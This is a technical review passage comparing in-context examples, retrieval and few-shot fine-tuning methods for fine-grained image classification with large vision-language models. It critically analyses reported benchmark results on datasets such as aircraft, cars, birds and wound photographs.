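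Another dataset, closer to fieldwork, consists of camera-trap photographs of nine kinds of animal. GPT-4o improved from 29.3% to 59.3% on it and Gemini from 59.6% to 66.7%, but both remained far from reliable even with hundreds of examples available.

The two models responded differently to longer prompts. Gemini's accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples on most datasets. Jiang and colleagues fitted the line

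accuracy ≈ a₀ + β · log₁₀(N + 1),

where a₀ is the accuracy without examples and N is the number of examples in the prompt. On Pets, β was 4.3 for Gemini, so each tenfold increase in examples added about 4.3 points. GPT-4o often got worse at first and improved only with many more examples. Its β on Pets was −3.7, even though its best score was 11 points above its starting point. A short trial with a few examples could therefore have suggested that examples were useless for GPT-4o.

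The two open models in the study, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit from examples. More recently, *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) found that examples can sharply reduce open models' accuracy. On small photographs from four everyday categories, Qwen2-VL 2B fell from 94% accuracy without examples to 38% with 64 correctly labelled ones. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B fell from 72% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

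A missing class can't explain the decline, because there were 64 examples and only four classes. The models still answered with valid labels, so the answer format was not the problem either. Rostami traced the failure to the connector and the earlier layers of the language model, where image and text are combined. On an artificial task with 16 examples, training a small add-on in these parts raised accuracy from 39% to 91%. Training one of the same size in the last layers did not help.

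These two models are very small, and the categories are not fine-grained. However, Rostami also observed the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger closed model, and found that the severity of the effect varied widely between models. The gains that Jiang's group measured with Gemini may therefore not carry over to another model, even one with a large enough context window.

### The labels behind the search

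Retrieval shortens the prompt, but the whole pool still needs labels. For Cars, Garosi and colleagues used a pool of 3,136 labelled images (16 for each of 196 classes), 39% as many as in the official training split. For Pets, the pool has 592 images, 16% as many as in the combined training and validation set that classifiers normally use. For Food-101, it has 1,616 images, about 2% as many as in the training split.

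A conventional classifier could train on the same smaller pools. Jindal et al. and Xiong et al. used full training sets as their pools, so they did not reduce the number of labels needed. With retrieved examples, Qwen2.5-VL reached 82.2% on CUB, where the best linear probe scored 93.3%, and 62.2% on Aircraft, where the DINOv3 probe scored 88.2%.

The size of the pool affects accuracy even when the number of images in the prompt stays the same. Xiong and colleagues removed up to 75% of CUB's training images and found that retrieved examples helped less as the pool shrank. A smaller pool is less likely to contain a bird of the right species in a similar pose. In Garosi's results, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on Cars rose from 59.6% at k = 4 to 74.2% at k = 8 and 83.1% at k = 16, but the pool grew along with the prompt, so the improvement can't be attributed to the longer prompt alone.

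Garosi and colleagues also describe LVLMs as about twice as sample-efficient as CLIP, meaning that they gain more from the same number of labelled images. They base this on relative improvement, which was over 50% for some LVLMs and at most about 25% for the small CLIP. This measure favours models that start with low scores. Qwen2-VL improved far more than CLIP on Cars largely because it began at 16.4%, and it ended level with the larger CLIP using Tip-Adapter.

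### Examples without labels

Garosi and colleagues' own method, CIRCLE, avoids human labels by letting the LVLM label the examples itself. It is for open-world classification and works as follows:

1. The user provides a set of unlabelled images, 16 in the main experiments.
2. The LVLM names each image separately.
3. For each image, the LVLM sees the other 15 with their current names and suggests a new name. This step repeats for several rounds.
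4. The 16 images and their final names become the examples for the query image.

The images are meant to provide context for one another. If most of them are labelled with dog breeds, the model is more likely to replace the label "dog" on another image with a breed. Using the names from step 2 without refinement often made the answers worse than giving no examples.

On Cars and Aircraft, CIRCLE raised Phi-3.5-Vision's average Llama inclusion score, which uses a language model as the judge, from 54.2% to 99.6%. Taken at face value, this would put a small LVLM with no labelled images ahead of the best trained classifiers.

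Concept similarity gives very different results. CIRCLE often returns a list of possible names, and this measure can score either the best match in the list or the median. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 33.6 on the best match and 33.1 on the median. If the lists had usually contained the right variant, the best match would have been close to 100.

Very general answers typically score near 33 on these datasets. LLaVA-OneVision scored 30.8 on both versions of the measure with either four or eight random examples, as expected if it labelled every picture only "car" or "airplane". Phi-3.5-Vision's 99.6% is therefore not evidence that it recognised the exact car or aircraft. As in Conti and colleagues' tests, the inclusion score accepted answers too general to be useful.

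The scoring may also have favoured CIRCLE. Garosi and colleagues found that the judge scored lists incorrectly, so they put CIRCLE's answers in a sentence saying that the object was one of the listed items. A judge could accept such a sentence even if most of the names in it were wrong.

Qwen2.5-VL's results are even more contradictory. On Cars and Aircraft, CIRCLE raised the model's inclusion score from 69.0% to 93.6% but lowered its best concept similarity from 68.6 to 36.6. The model's original answers were often closer to the exact name. Garosi and colleagues acknowledge that, without supervision, the examples can converge on names that are consistent with one another but wrong for the task.

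The results for flowers, pets and food are more encouraging. With CIRCLE, Qwen2-VL's inclusion score on these datasets rose from 64.0% to 87.3%, and its best concept similarity rose from 62.9 to 72.0. The median rose from 31.9 to 57.3. Unlabelled images can evidently help a model give more specific names for familiar subjects, although we can't tell from these scores what share of flowers or breeds it identified correctly.

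## Does the model learn from the examples or copy the nearest label?

The best LVLMs do more than copy the nearest label, because they often answer correctly when the most similar examples are mislabeled. However, they nearly always choose a name that appears in the prompt, and there is little evidence that a few photographs can teach them to detect a visual difference they could not detect before.

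### Four ways an example can help

Suppose the query is a photograph of a 737-300 and the prompt contains ten labelled photographs of airliners. These could raise accuracy in four ways:

- Format: the labels show that the expected answer is "Boeing 737-300" and not "a passenger jet".
- Shortlist: the labels reduce 100 possible variants to the few in the prompt, and the model picks among them using what it already knew about aircraft.
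- Copying: the model repeats the commonest label, or the label of the photograph most like the query.
- Comparison: the photographs show how a 737-300 differs from a 737-400, and the model looks for that difference in the query.

Using the example labels as a shortlist doesn't help with a class the model didn't learn in training, and copying the nearest example's label is only as accurate as the match. Comparing the image with the examples is therefore the most likely way to beat a k-NN vote on such classes.

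Several experiments can help distinguish these explanations. Removing the example photographs but keeping their labels prevents comparison, but the model can still pick up the format, use the shortlist or repeat the most common label. Shuffling the labels within the prompt has a similar effect, because each name appears as often as before but is no longer paired with its own photograph. Replacing the class names with invented words removes any help from what the model had already learned about the names, leaving copying and comparison as possible explanations. The retriever's own vote shows how accurate simple copying would be, although a model that beats it may just be finding a closer match with a better vision encoder.

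Rostami proposes a warning sign called the copy rate, the share of answers that match the label of the last example in the prompt. If the examples are random and balanced over C classes, a model that is always right has a copy rate of about 1/C, or 25% for four classes. A much higher rate means the model is copying. The copy rate is harder to interpret with retrieved examples, because the last label is often the right answer.

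### Tasks that are clear without examples

*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that are well defined without examples from tasks that need examples to define them. Answering a factual question about a picture is well defined, but sorting objects into made-up categories is impossible without examples. Choosing an aircraft variant from a list is also well defined. Naming an aircraft without a list falls in between, because the required level of detail is unclear.

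Huang and colleagues, who concentrated on well-defined tasks, first asked two older LVLMs, OpenFlamingo and Idefics2, questions about pictures. The examples came either from the same dataset as the question or from another dataset with the same type of task. If the models had learned how to answer such questions, both kinds of example should have helped. OpenFlamingo improved steadily with more examples from the same dataset but gained little or nothing from the other dataset. Format was at least part of the reason. In one case, the evaluators' exact matching rejected a correct answer because it had two words instead of one.

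They then tested newer models with 3 to 72 billion weights, along with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using up to eight examples. For models trained to reason, the examples included worked-out reasoning. On OK-VQA, which tests general knowledge and scores answers by matching them against a list, examples helped 10 of 12 models, raising Llama 3.2 11B's score from 20.1% to 44.0%. On three reasoning datasets, where a language model judged the answers, examples raised the score in only 15 of 42 comparisons, even though each comparison used the best of four prompt sizes. Improving the reasoning in the examples changed two models' scores by less than 2.5 points in either direction.

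Huang and colleagues conclude that current LVLMs do not use examples effectively. The large gains under answer matching fit the format explanation well. But these results are weak evidence about classification, because an example about one bus gives little information about the next question, whereas a retrieved photograph of a 737-300 may be labelled with the exact answer.

dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested whether LVLMs use the example images when writing captions. They gave seven models, with 4 to 9 billion weights, similar images with their captions, and then repeated the test with the example images blacked out. Most models scored about the same. Both versions of InstructBLIP even improved on two of the three test sets.

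Removing the images improved three models, but Idefics2 (before instruction tuning) and one InstructBLIP model did much worse, especially with few examples. Black images had not hurt Idefics2 in the same way, so the likely cause is the unfamiliar prompt structure rather than the loss of visual information. Attention also varied between models. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave the example images almost no attention, while InstructBLIP with the Vicuna language model concentrated on the images and ignored the captions.

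dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the models relied mainly on the text of the examples. Captioning is a task where this works well, though, because a caption already describes its image. The label "737-300" says nothing about the length of the aircraft or its number of windows, so a model that ignored the photographs would lose much more.

### Tasks that need the example images

The results are very different when the task requires the example images. In *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) began by confirming that ordinary question answering does not require them. Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% on VQAv2 without examples, 78.7% with the text of four examples, and 79.1% with their text and images.

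They then built TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks that a model cannot solve reliably without the example images. One task shows clock faces with numbers as answers, and the model has to work out that each answer is the product of the two numbers the hands point to. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Idefics3 | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 36.4 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
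| Four examples, text only | 41.0 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Four random examples with images | 77.7 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| Four retrieved examples with images | 79.7 | 43.4 | 47.1 |
| Four examples with images, after DARA training | 83.0 | 48.7 | 52.8 |

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that Qwen2-VL uses the example images, although their paper emphasises that LVLMs neglect them. Adding the images to four random examples raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 37 points, so format and a shortlist of answers can't explain most of its gain from the examples. The other two models gained much less from the images.

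Naming characters was the task closest to recognition. Qwen2-VL scored 24.3% with text-only examples, 83.3% with random images and 94.0% with retrieved ones. The model must have used the images, but it could have simply found the most similar image and copied its label.

Their remedy, DARA, increases the attention that the model gives to images. An attention layer computes a score s_ij for how much position i should draw on position j, and softmax turns the scores into weights. For every position j that belongs to an image, DARA replaces the score with

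s'_ij = f_j · s_ij,

where f_j is a trained factor. Each attention head in the first layer has one factor per image, so four examples and a query need 5 × 32 = 160 factors in a model with 32 heads. In one comparison, the share of attention on images rose from 28% to 46.7%. Average accuracy was 3 to 6 points higher than with retrieved examples and no training.

DARA trains these factors on 30 labelled examples of the task, so it is less convenient than in-context learning alone, but factors trained on one task also raised scores on others by up to 4.7 points. DARA made little difference on standard question-answering and captioning datasets, as one would expect if those datasets do not require the example images.

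*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* offers stronger evidence that examples can change how a model looks at an image. Its tests use edited pictures that contradict what the model learned to expect, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Because the examples have balanced answers and the same sets of examples are used for all the queries, copying a label from the prompt would do no better than guessing.

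Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on the edited pictures but by only 2.9 points on normal ones. If the model had learned only the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both. In the models tested, the examples also shifted attention away from features that identify the animal and towards its legs. Hiding the identifying features from a 32-billion-weight model improved its counting by 14.2 points without any examples. Smaller models gained less from the examples, and shuffling the labels barely affected them, so their gains probably came mostly from the format.

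These results also help explain why Huang and colleagues found so little benefit from examples. Examples do little when a model's default answer is already right. They can help a lot when the model can detect the relevant feature but still gives its default answer.

Examples do not seem to give the model a visual ability it lacks. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs. When the task was to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others. An airliner has far more than 16 windows, so labelled photographs are unlikely to teach a model to tell a 737-300 from a 737-400 by counting windows.

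### A test on wound photographs

For real classification tasks, the clearest comparison between copying labels and using examples in other ways comes from medicine. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LVLMs small enough to run on a laptop. The larger of its two datasets, from Kaggle, has ten classes, including burns, bruises and pressure wounds. It has 1,219 labelled images in the support pool and 250 test images.

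The prompt always listed the ten class names and asked for one of them in the exact spelling, so the examples added little information about format. It included no examples, ten random ones, or the ten that a small CLIP model rated most similar to the query. The control was a vote among the labels of the ten retrieved images, weighted by each image's similarity to the query. It was right for 70.8% of the test images. The table shows results for five of the models, in percent. The last three columns are for retrieved examples.

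| Model | No examples | 10 random | 10 retrieved | Answer is one of the labels shown | Correct when the vote is right | Correct when the vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 58.0 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 31.6 | 45.6 | 78.0 | 98.4 | 92.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 28.0 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 34.2 |
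| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 12.8 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 24.7 |

A large accuracy gain can be misleading. Retrieved examples raised Qwen 3.5 2B's accuracy by 42 points, but the model still got one fewer image right than the vote (176 versus 177).

The two largest models clearly did more than repeat the most common label in the prompt. A vote among the prompt's labels was wrong on 73 images, and Qwen 3.5 27B got 45 of these right. It gave an answer from outside the prompt on only five of the 250 images, so at least 40 of those 45 correct answers were labels that were in the prompt but had lost the vote.

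It could have done this by comparing the wounds, by finding a closer match with its own vision encoder, or by using its medical knowledge to choose from the shortlist. The shortlist explanation fits the numbers quite well. When the vote was wrong, Qwen 3.5 27B was right 61.6% of the time, close to its 58.0% accuracy on all images without examples. Gemma 4 26B was right 63.0% of the time when the vote was wrong, compared with 64.8% on all images without examples. These models may have followed the retrieved labels when those seemed plausible and relied on their own knowledge otherwise.

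This isn't proof, because the images the vote gets wrong are probably harder than average, so a model without examples might do worse on them than on the whole set. Qwen 3.5 4B also did better on these images (43.8%) than overall without examples (31.6%). A prompt with the ten labels but no photographs would help separate the explanations. The same uncertainty applies to Qwen2-VL's large lead over the vote on aircraft, since that model could already identify half of the aircraft without examples.

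On the second dataset, Medetec, results were similar, but accuracy was lower. The vote scored 46.7%, and Qwen 3.5 27B rose from 36.7% without examples to 63.3% with retrieved ones. When the vote was wrong, Qwen was right 35.4% of the time, again close to its accuracy without examples. This test set has only 90 images, and Gemma 4 26B's ten-point lead over the vote was not statistically significant.

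Martvel and colleagues also cut the Kaggle support pool to a quarter of its size, or 305 images. Qwen 3.5 27B's accuracy then fell from 86.0% to 76.9% with retrieved examples, but only from 63.6% to 60.7% with random ones. The gain from retrieval therefore depends on finding close matches. This is consistent with the model copying labels, comparing images, or choosing from a shortlist that contains the right name more often.

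The best conventional classifier trained on the same images scored 80.8% with the full pool and 66.6% with a quarter of it. On this dataset, in-context learning was more accurate and lost less accuracy with fewer labels. But the classifiers started from older networks pretrained on ImageNet, and a stronger encoder might have narrowed the gap. Martvel and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates but then split the images at random, so different photographs of the same wound may have ended up in both the pool and the test set. If so, the results overstate how well retrieval would work for a new patient.

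### Choosing more useful examples

If models only copied labels, the ideal retriever would only need to find images of the right class. In *GRIP*, Allabadi, Sodano and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity is a poor guide to which examples help. They took the 16 nearest neighbours of each training image, put them in the prompt one at a time and recorded whether the LVLM then answered correctly. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, the helpful neighbours had an average similarity rank of 8.0 for Qwen2.5-VL and 8.2 for Idefics2, close to the 8.5 expected from a random order.

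This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a neighbour counted as helpful even if the model would have been right without it. For an easy image, all 16 neighbours counted as helpful, so their average rank was 8.5 however well similarity predicts which neighbours help. Qwen2.5-VL identified 75.9% of the test animals without examples, so many of the images were probably easy.

GRIP trains a CLIP encoder to rank the helpful neighbours higher. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on Pets was 83.9% with GRIP and 78.2% with ordinary CLIP retrieval. For Idefics2, most of the gain came from ordinary retrieval, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 86.2%. GRIP added another 2.3 points.

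The trained retriever may simply have become better at finding animals of the same breed, whose labels the LVLM could copy. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a retriever trained on Idefics2's answers raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy only to 79.3%. A retriever that had just learned the breeds should have worked about equally well for both models. Either way, Allabadi and colleagues trained the retriever on labelled images from the dataset, so GRIP still needs dataset-specific training, but for the retriever instead of a classifier.

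*ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains an LVLM to search for its own examples, but its main tests include none of the standard fine-grained datasets.

### Why random examples help with wounds but not aircraft

Random examples slightly improved results on wounds but severely reduced Qwen2-VL's accuracy on aircraft. A tendency to answer with a name from the prompt could explain both results.

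*In-Context Fixation* (2026) shows this tendency in text-only language models. When the examples were labeled with five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and a real answer such as "dog" less than 0.2%. When all the examples had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Earlier work found that random labels do little harm, which makes sense if the models use examples mainly to identify the possible answers.

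If ten wound classes are equally common, ten random example photographs include the right class about 65% of the time, compared with 15% for the 16 random aircraft photographs. A model that always picked a name from the prompt could therefore do fairly well on wounds but would fail on most aircraft.

Larger models do not seem to choose only from the names in the examples. If Qwen 3.5 27B had done so, it would have had to choose correctly almost every time the right name appeared to reach 63.6% on wounds with random examples. More likely, it sometimes chose a name from the full list that was not in the examples. Qwen2-VL, however, scored 2.3% on aircraft, far below the 15% it could have reached by choosing correctly whenever the right name appeared in the examples.

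## Does training on the same few examples do better?

Training a model on a few labelled images can work better than putting them in its prompt, and each later prediction then takes much less computation. With four labelled photographs of each aircraft variant, trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL identified between 65% and 77% of the aircraft. The same model without training identified 61%, using prompt examples retrieved from a pool four times as large. The benefit varies between datasets and training methods, and the best of these results also depended on a second model.

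### Ways to learn from a few labels

A linear probe is the simplest way to use 400 labelled photographs, four for each of the 100 aircraft variants. It doesn't use the class names, so it learns each variant from only four photographs.

Supervised fine-tuning trains an LVLM to write the right name when it sees the photograph. The loss is the cross-entropy for each piece of the name, so the model can build on whatever it already associates with "Boeing 737-300". Changing all of its weights takes a lot of memory and can lead to overfitting. Researchers therefore often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

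W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

Reinforcement learning never shows the model the right answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, had an LVLM reason about each training photograph and answer several times. Each answer earned a reward of 1 for the right class or 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for following the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the reward r_i of each answer with the rewards of the other answers to the same photograph:

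A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose the model gives eight answers, all in the right format, and two are the correct "737-300". Each right answer has an A_i of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that photograph. The method therefore mainly strengthens names the model already sometimes gives. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

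### What full training sets did for early LVLMs

In 2024, LVLMs were often much worse classifiers than the contrastive models that supplied their encoders. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) tested ten LVLMs on four datasets. With all 196 class names in the prompt, the highest LVLM score on Cars was 66.6%, compared with 77.5% for the CLIP model that supplied LLaVA's encoder.

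Zhang and colleagues then tested the possible causes. Rewording the question changed accuracy on ImageNet by only about three points. Reducing the number of options from 100 to two narrowed the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP from 46 points to six. Answers outside the list were a larger problem. When the researchers chose the most probable class name, after correcting for names that were likely regardless of the image, LLaVA's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 22.8% to 47.6%, compared with 74.8% for CLIP.

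The remaining possible explanations were the information that reaches the language model and how the model learns to name things. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in percent on two fine-grained datasets. All the trained systems used the full training sets.

| System | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, free answer | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, most probable class name | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer | 96.2 | 82.8 |
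| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned on captions containing the class name | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned to give the class name | 97.6 | 90.4 |
| Linear classifier on LLaVA's CLIP encoder | 98.6 | 91.5 |

The score of zero on Cars understates the model's ability, because an answer counted only if it contained the complete class name. Ranking the class names instead gave 48.8%, so the model could distinguish some of the cars. The probe on the last layer shows that most, but not all, of the information needed for classification was still present there.

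Fine-tuning just the connector between the vision encoder and the language model closed nearly all of the gap. Training the language model as well, with LoRA, added only 0.3 points on each dataset. Learning to write a class name is therefore not much harder than learning to pick a class number.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a lack of training data. LLaVA identified 82.7% of images from ImageNet classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% from classes that appeared fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy was unrelated to how often a class appeared in LLaVA's training data, and so was LLaVA's after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

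These experiments show that an LVLM can learn fine-grained classes from thousands of labelled images. The linear classifier, a simpler method that used the same encoder and labels, was about one point more accurate than the fine-tuned LVLM on both datasets.

### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) compares in-context learning with fine-tuning on one LVLM, OpenFlamingo-4B, each with and without true labels. For in-context learning without true labels, the model labels the images itself and revises those labels over several rounds, much as in CIRCLE.

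Their fine-tuning without labels also relies on the model's own judgement:

1. A copy of the model with LoRA weights proposes a class for each of several images.
2. The original model reads the images and proposed classes as one sequence, and computes how probable each class is given the pairs before it.
3. Training adjusts the LoRA weights so that the copy proposes classes that are more probable together.

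If the copy gives different names to two similar plates of ramen, the second name will probably look unlikely after the first. Giving every image the same name would also be consistent, so the method penalizes using too few classes.

| Method on Food-101 | True labels used | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | none | 58.4 |
| In-context learning, model's own labels | none | 61.8 |
| In-context learning, true labels | those of the prompt images | 61.7 |
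| Fine-tuning, model's own judgement | none | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuning, true labels | whole training set | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning without any true labels beat in-context learning with true labels by 19 points. True labels did not improve in-context learning, which suggests that OpenFlamingo learned little from the examples except the format and the kind of answer.

The comparison is uneven, though, because supervised fine-tuning used all the labelled training images, while each prompt contained only a few. Even the fine-tuning without labels learned from thousands of photographs. Gadetsky and colleagues also chose prompt examples at random with balanced labels, and retrieved examples would probably have helped much more. In earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, retrieval raised another OpenFlamingo model's scores on cars and birds by 30 to 53 points.

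GPT-4o, a stronger model, gained little more from random examples. On 100 ImageNet classes, it scored 76.1% without examples, 79.0% with examples it had labelled itself and 79.5% with true labels. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-4o with their method, which requires access to the model's weights.

### Four labelled images per class

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL 2B separately on Flowers, Pets, Aircraft and Cars. Average accuracy rose from 56.0% to 80.3% with one image per class, and to 85.3% with 16. Supervised fine-tuning on the same images gave 51.7% with one image per class and 64.0% with 16. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, repeats the one-image result and adds training in web search and image manipulation.

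One photograph per class is hardly enough to teach a model to distinguish 196 types of car, so most of the gain probably came from knowledge the model already had. That would also explain why 15 more photographs per class added only five points.

The results on Cars are hard to reconcile with later work. Liu and colleagues reported 95.3% with four images per class, more than the 90.55% that Yu and colleagues reached by fine-tuning an LVLM on the full training set. *ToolFG* (Xue, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 64.8% for Visual-RFT with four images per class, despite using a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The untrained models scored similarly, at 56.8% and 57.9%. It is unclear why the results after training differ so much, but the *ToolFG* figures are safer to rely on because they come from a comparison of several methods on the same test.

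Two of the other methods in that comparison also train an LVLM to reason about the image:

- DiVE-k, by Kumar, Sadhu and Nevatia, collects the model's most likely answers for a training image and turns them into a multiple-choice question. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for choosing correctly among classes that it tends to confuse.
- Fine-R1, by He, Geng and Peng, trains the model to examine fine details through step-by-step reasoning.

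MaPLe and PromptSRC adapt CLIP instead. They keep its original weights frozen and train a small number of additional input vectors.

The next table gives accuracies in percent. The first two rows come from Garosi and colleagues' in-context learning experiments, and the others come from Xue and colleagues. All LVLM results are for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

| Method | Labels per class | Aircraft | Cars | CUB | Flowers | Pets |
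|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples (Garosi) | 0 | 48.5 | 17.3 | – | 73.2 | 85.9 |
| 16 retrieved examples (Garosi) | 16 | 60.8 | 69.0 | – | 98.3 | 85.2 |
| No training (Xue) | 0 | 52.5 | 57.9 | 51.6 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| Visual-RFT | 4 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 84.8 | 83.1 |
| Fine-R1 | 4 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| DiVE-k | 4 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| ToolFG | 4 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
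| MaPLe, with CLIP | 4 | 32.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 84.6 | 95.3 |
| PromptSRC, with CLIP | 4 | 36.8 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 92.4 | 94.6 |

Training has the clearest advantage on Aircraft. All four trained LVLMs beat in-context learning while using a quarter as many labels, and the untrained model's scores in the two studies were only four points apart. On Flowers, in-context learning was more accurate than any trained model, but this may be because it had a larger pool of examples.

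The two studies are harder to compare on Cars because the same untrained model scored 17.3% in one and 57.9% in the other. Garosi and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, their best model on this dataset, with four labels per car. It reached 59.6% with four retrieved examples, below every trained model in the table. Some of that difference could again come from how the two groups posed the question.

In Martvel and colleagues' test on wound photographs, prompting also outperformed classifiers trained on the same number of labeled examples, although those classifiers started from older encoders.

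For birds, cars, flowers and pets, an LVLM may not be the best model to train. PromptSRC, which only adapts CLIP, beat Visual-RFT, Fine-R1 and DiVE-k on all four datasets. But on Aircraft, it trailed all three by at least 28 points. CLIP is already weak on aircraft names, and training on four photographs of each variant evidently isn't enough to make up for that.

### What the tools add

ToolFG is the most accurate method in the comparison, but it learns from more than the four labels. It gives the LVLM a set of small programs that can, for example, enlarge part of the image or measure the colours of a bird's breast. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a model might describe a bird's tail as "not long", whereas a measurement of about half the body length points to a boat-tailed grackle.

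The training has two stages. In the first, a larger proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, tries sequences of tool calls on the training images. Qwen2.5-VL learns to imitate a sequence that led to the right class and to avoid a similar one that led to a wrong class. The second stage alternates between reinforcement learning and improving the tools. A language model repairs tools that Qwen uses often with poor results, removes those that are neither used nor useful, and writes new ones.

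Xue and colleagues tested how much each stage contributed on half of the CUB species. Accuracy was 84.8% with both stages, 74.3% without Gemini's demonstrations and 73.8% without the second stage. Visual-RFT, which uses neither demonstrations nor tools, scored 70.0% on the same species. The tools therefore seem to help somewhat even without Gemini's demonstrations, but much of ToolFG's lead depends on those demonstrations.

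*On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) found that reinforcement learning generally worked better than supervised fine-tuning on visual tasks, but that encouraging models to think longer did not always help. The paper suggests that these tasks may depend more on recognition than on reasoning.

### Classes left out of the training

In-context learning lets a user add a class at any time, so a trained model also needs to work on classes it was not trained on. Xue and colleagues tested this by splitting the classes of each dataset in half. They trained on one half, the base classes, and tested on both halves. The names of the other half, the novel classes, never appeared during this training. Qwen2.5-VL's general training probably included many of those names, so "novel" here only means absent from the training on base classes.

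| Method | CUB, base / novel | Aircraft, base / novel | Average of five datasets, base / novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | 63.3 / 48.2 | 50.3 / 54.3 | 68.9 / 70.5 |
| PromptSRC, with CLIP | 84.3 / 49.5 | 42.7 / 37.9 | 79.7 / 67.2 |
| Visual-RFT | 70.0 / 60.0 | 66.4 / 67.8 | 76.8 / 77.1 |
| DiVE-k | 80.5 / 65.5 | 68.1 / 69.1 | 80.8 / 78.8 |
| ToolFG | 84.8 / 73.0 | 75.6 / 76.5 | 89.3 / 86.6 |

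The base and novel classes are not equally difficult, so each score should be compared with the untrained model's score on the same classes. Visual-RFT gained an average of 7.9 points on the base classes and 6.6 on the novel ones. DiVE-k gained 11.9 and 8.3, and ToolFG gained 20.4 and 16.1. The gains on the novel classes, which were left out of training, were 70% to 84% as large as those on the base classes.

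The models must therefore have learned something general, such as how specific an answer should be or which details to examine. If they had mainly memorised the look of the base classes, they would have improved little on the novel classes. Angheben and colleagues similarly found that training on birds made a model better at naming cars and aircraft.

Training rarely reduced accuracy on other classes in these tests. Among the LVLM methods, accuracy fell only on Pets, where the untrained model already identified 93.3% of the novel breeds and Visual-RFT identified 92.8%. By contrast, much of what PromptSRC learned on CUB was probably specific to the birds it trained on. It scored 35 points higher on base classes than on novel ones, compared with a 15-point gap for the untrained LVLM.

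Xue and colleagues also trained one model on the base classes of all five datasets together. Visual-RFT's average accuracy on novel classes was only 0.9 points lower than with separate training, and ToolFG's was 0.7 points higher. One trained model can therefore cover several domains, which reduces prompting's advantage in convenience.

### Effects on other abilities

Supervised fine-tuning can cause more damage outside the classification task. Zhang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about the objects in ImageNet pictures, such as where an animal comes from. LLaVA-1.5 scored about 38% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ImageNet labels alone lowered its score to 30.6%, even though the model became much better at recognising the objects. Fine-tuning instead on a mixture of ImageNet labels and LLaVA's general instruction data raised the score to 49.8%.

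*Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on how fine-grained training can weaken a model's other abilities, a problem Yu and colleagues also observed with InternVL. Training on six fine-grained datasets after the general training cut the model's score on questions about documents from 42.4% to 20.4%, and on questions about charts from 27.4% to 13.5%. Mixing the fine-grained images with the general data instead kept the scores at 41.1% and 26.8%.

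Pang and colleagues found that InternVL's accuracy levelled off only after almost ten passes over the fine-grained data. Combining several labelled photographs into one mosaic image sped up learning and raised accuracy by about one point. Including the data earlier, when the connector is trained to link images with text, improved recognition by up to 10 points and largely preserved the model's general abilities.

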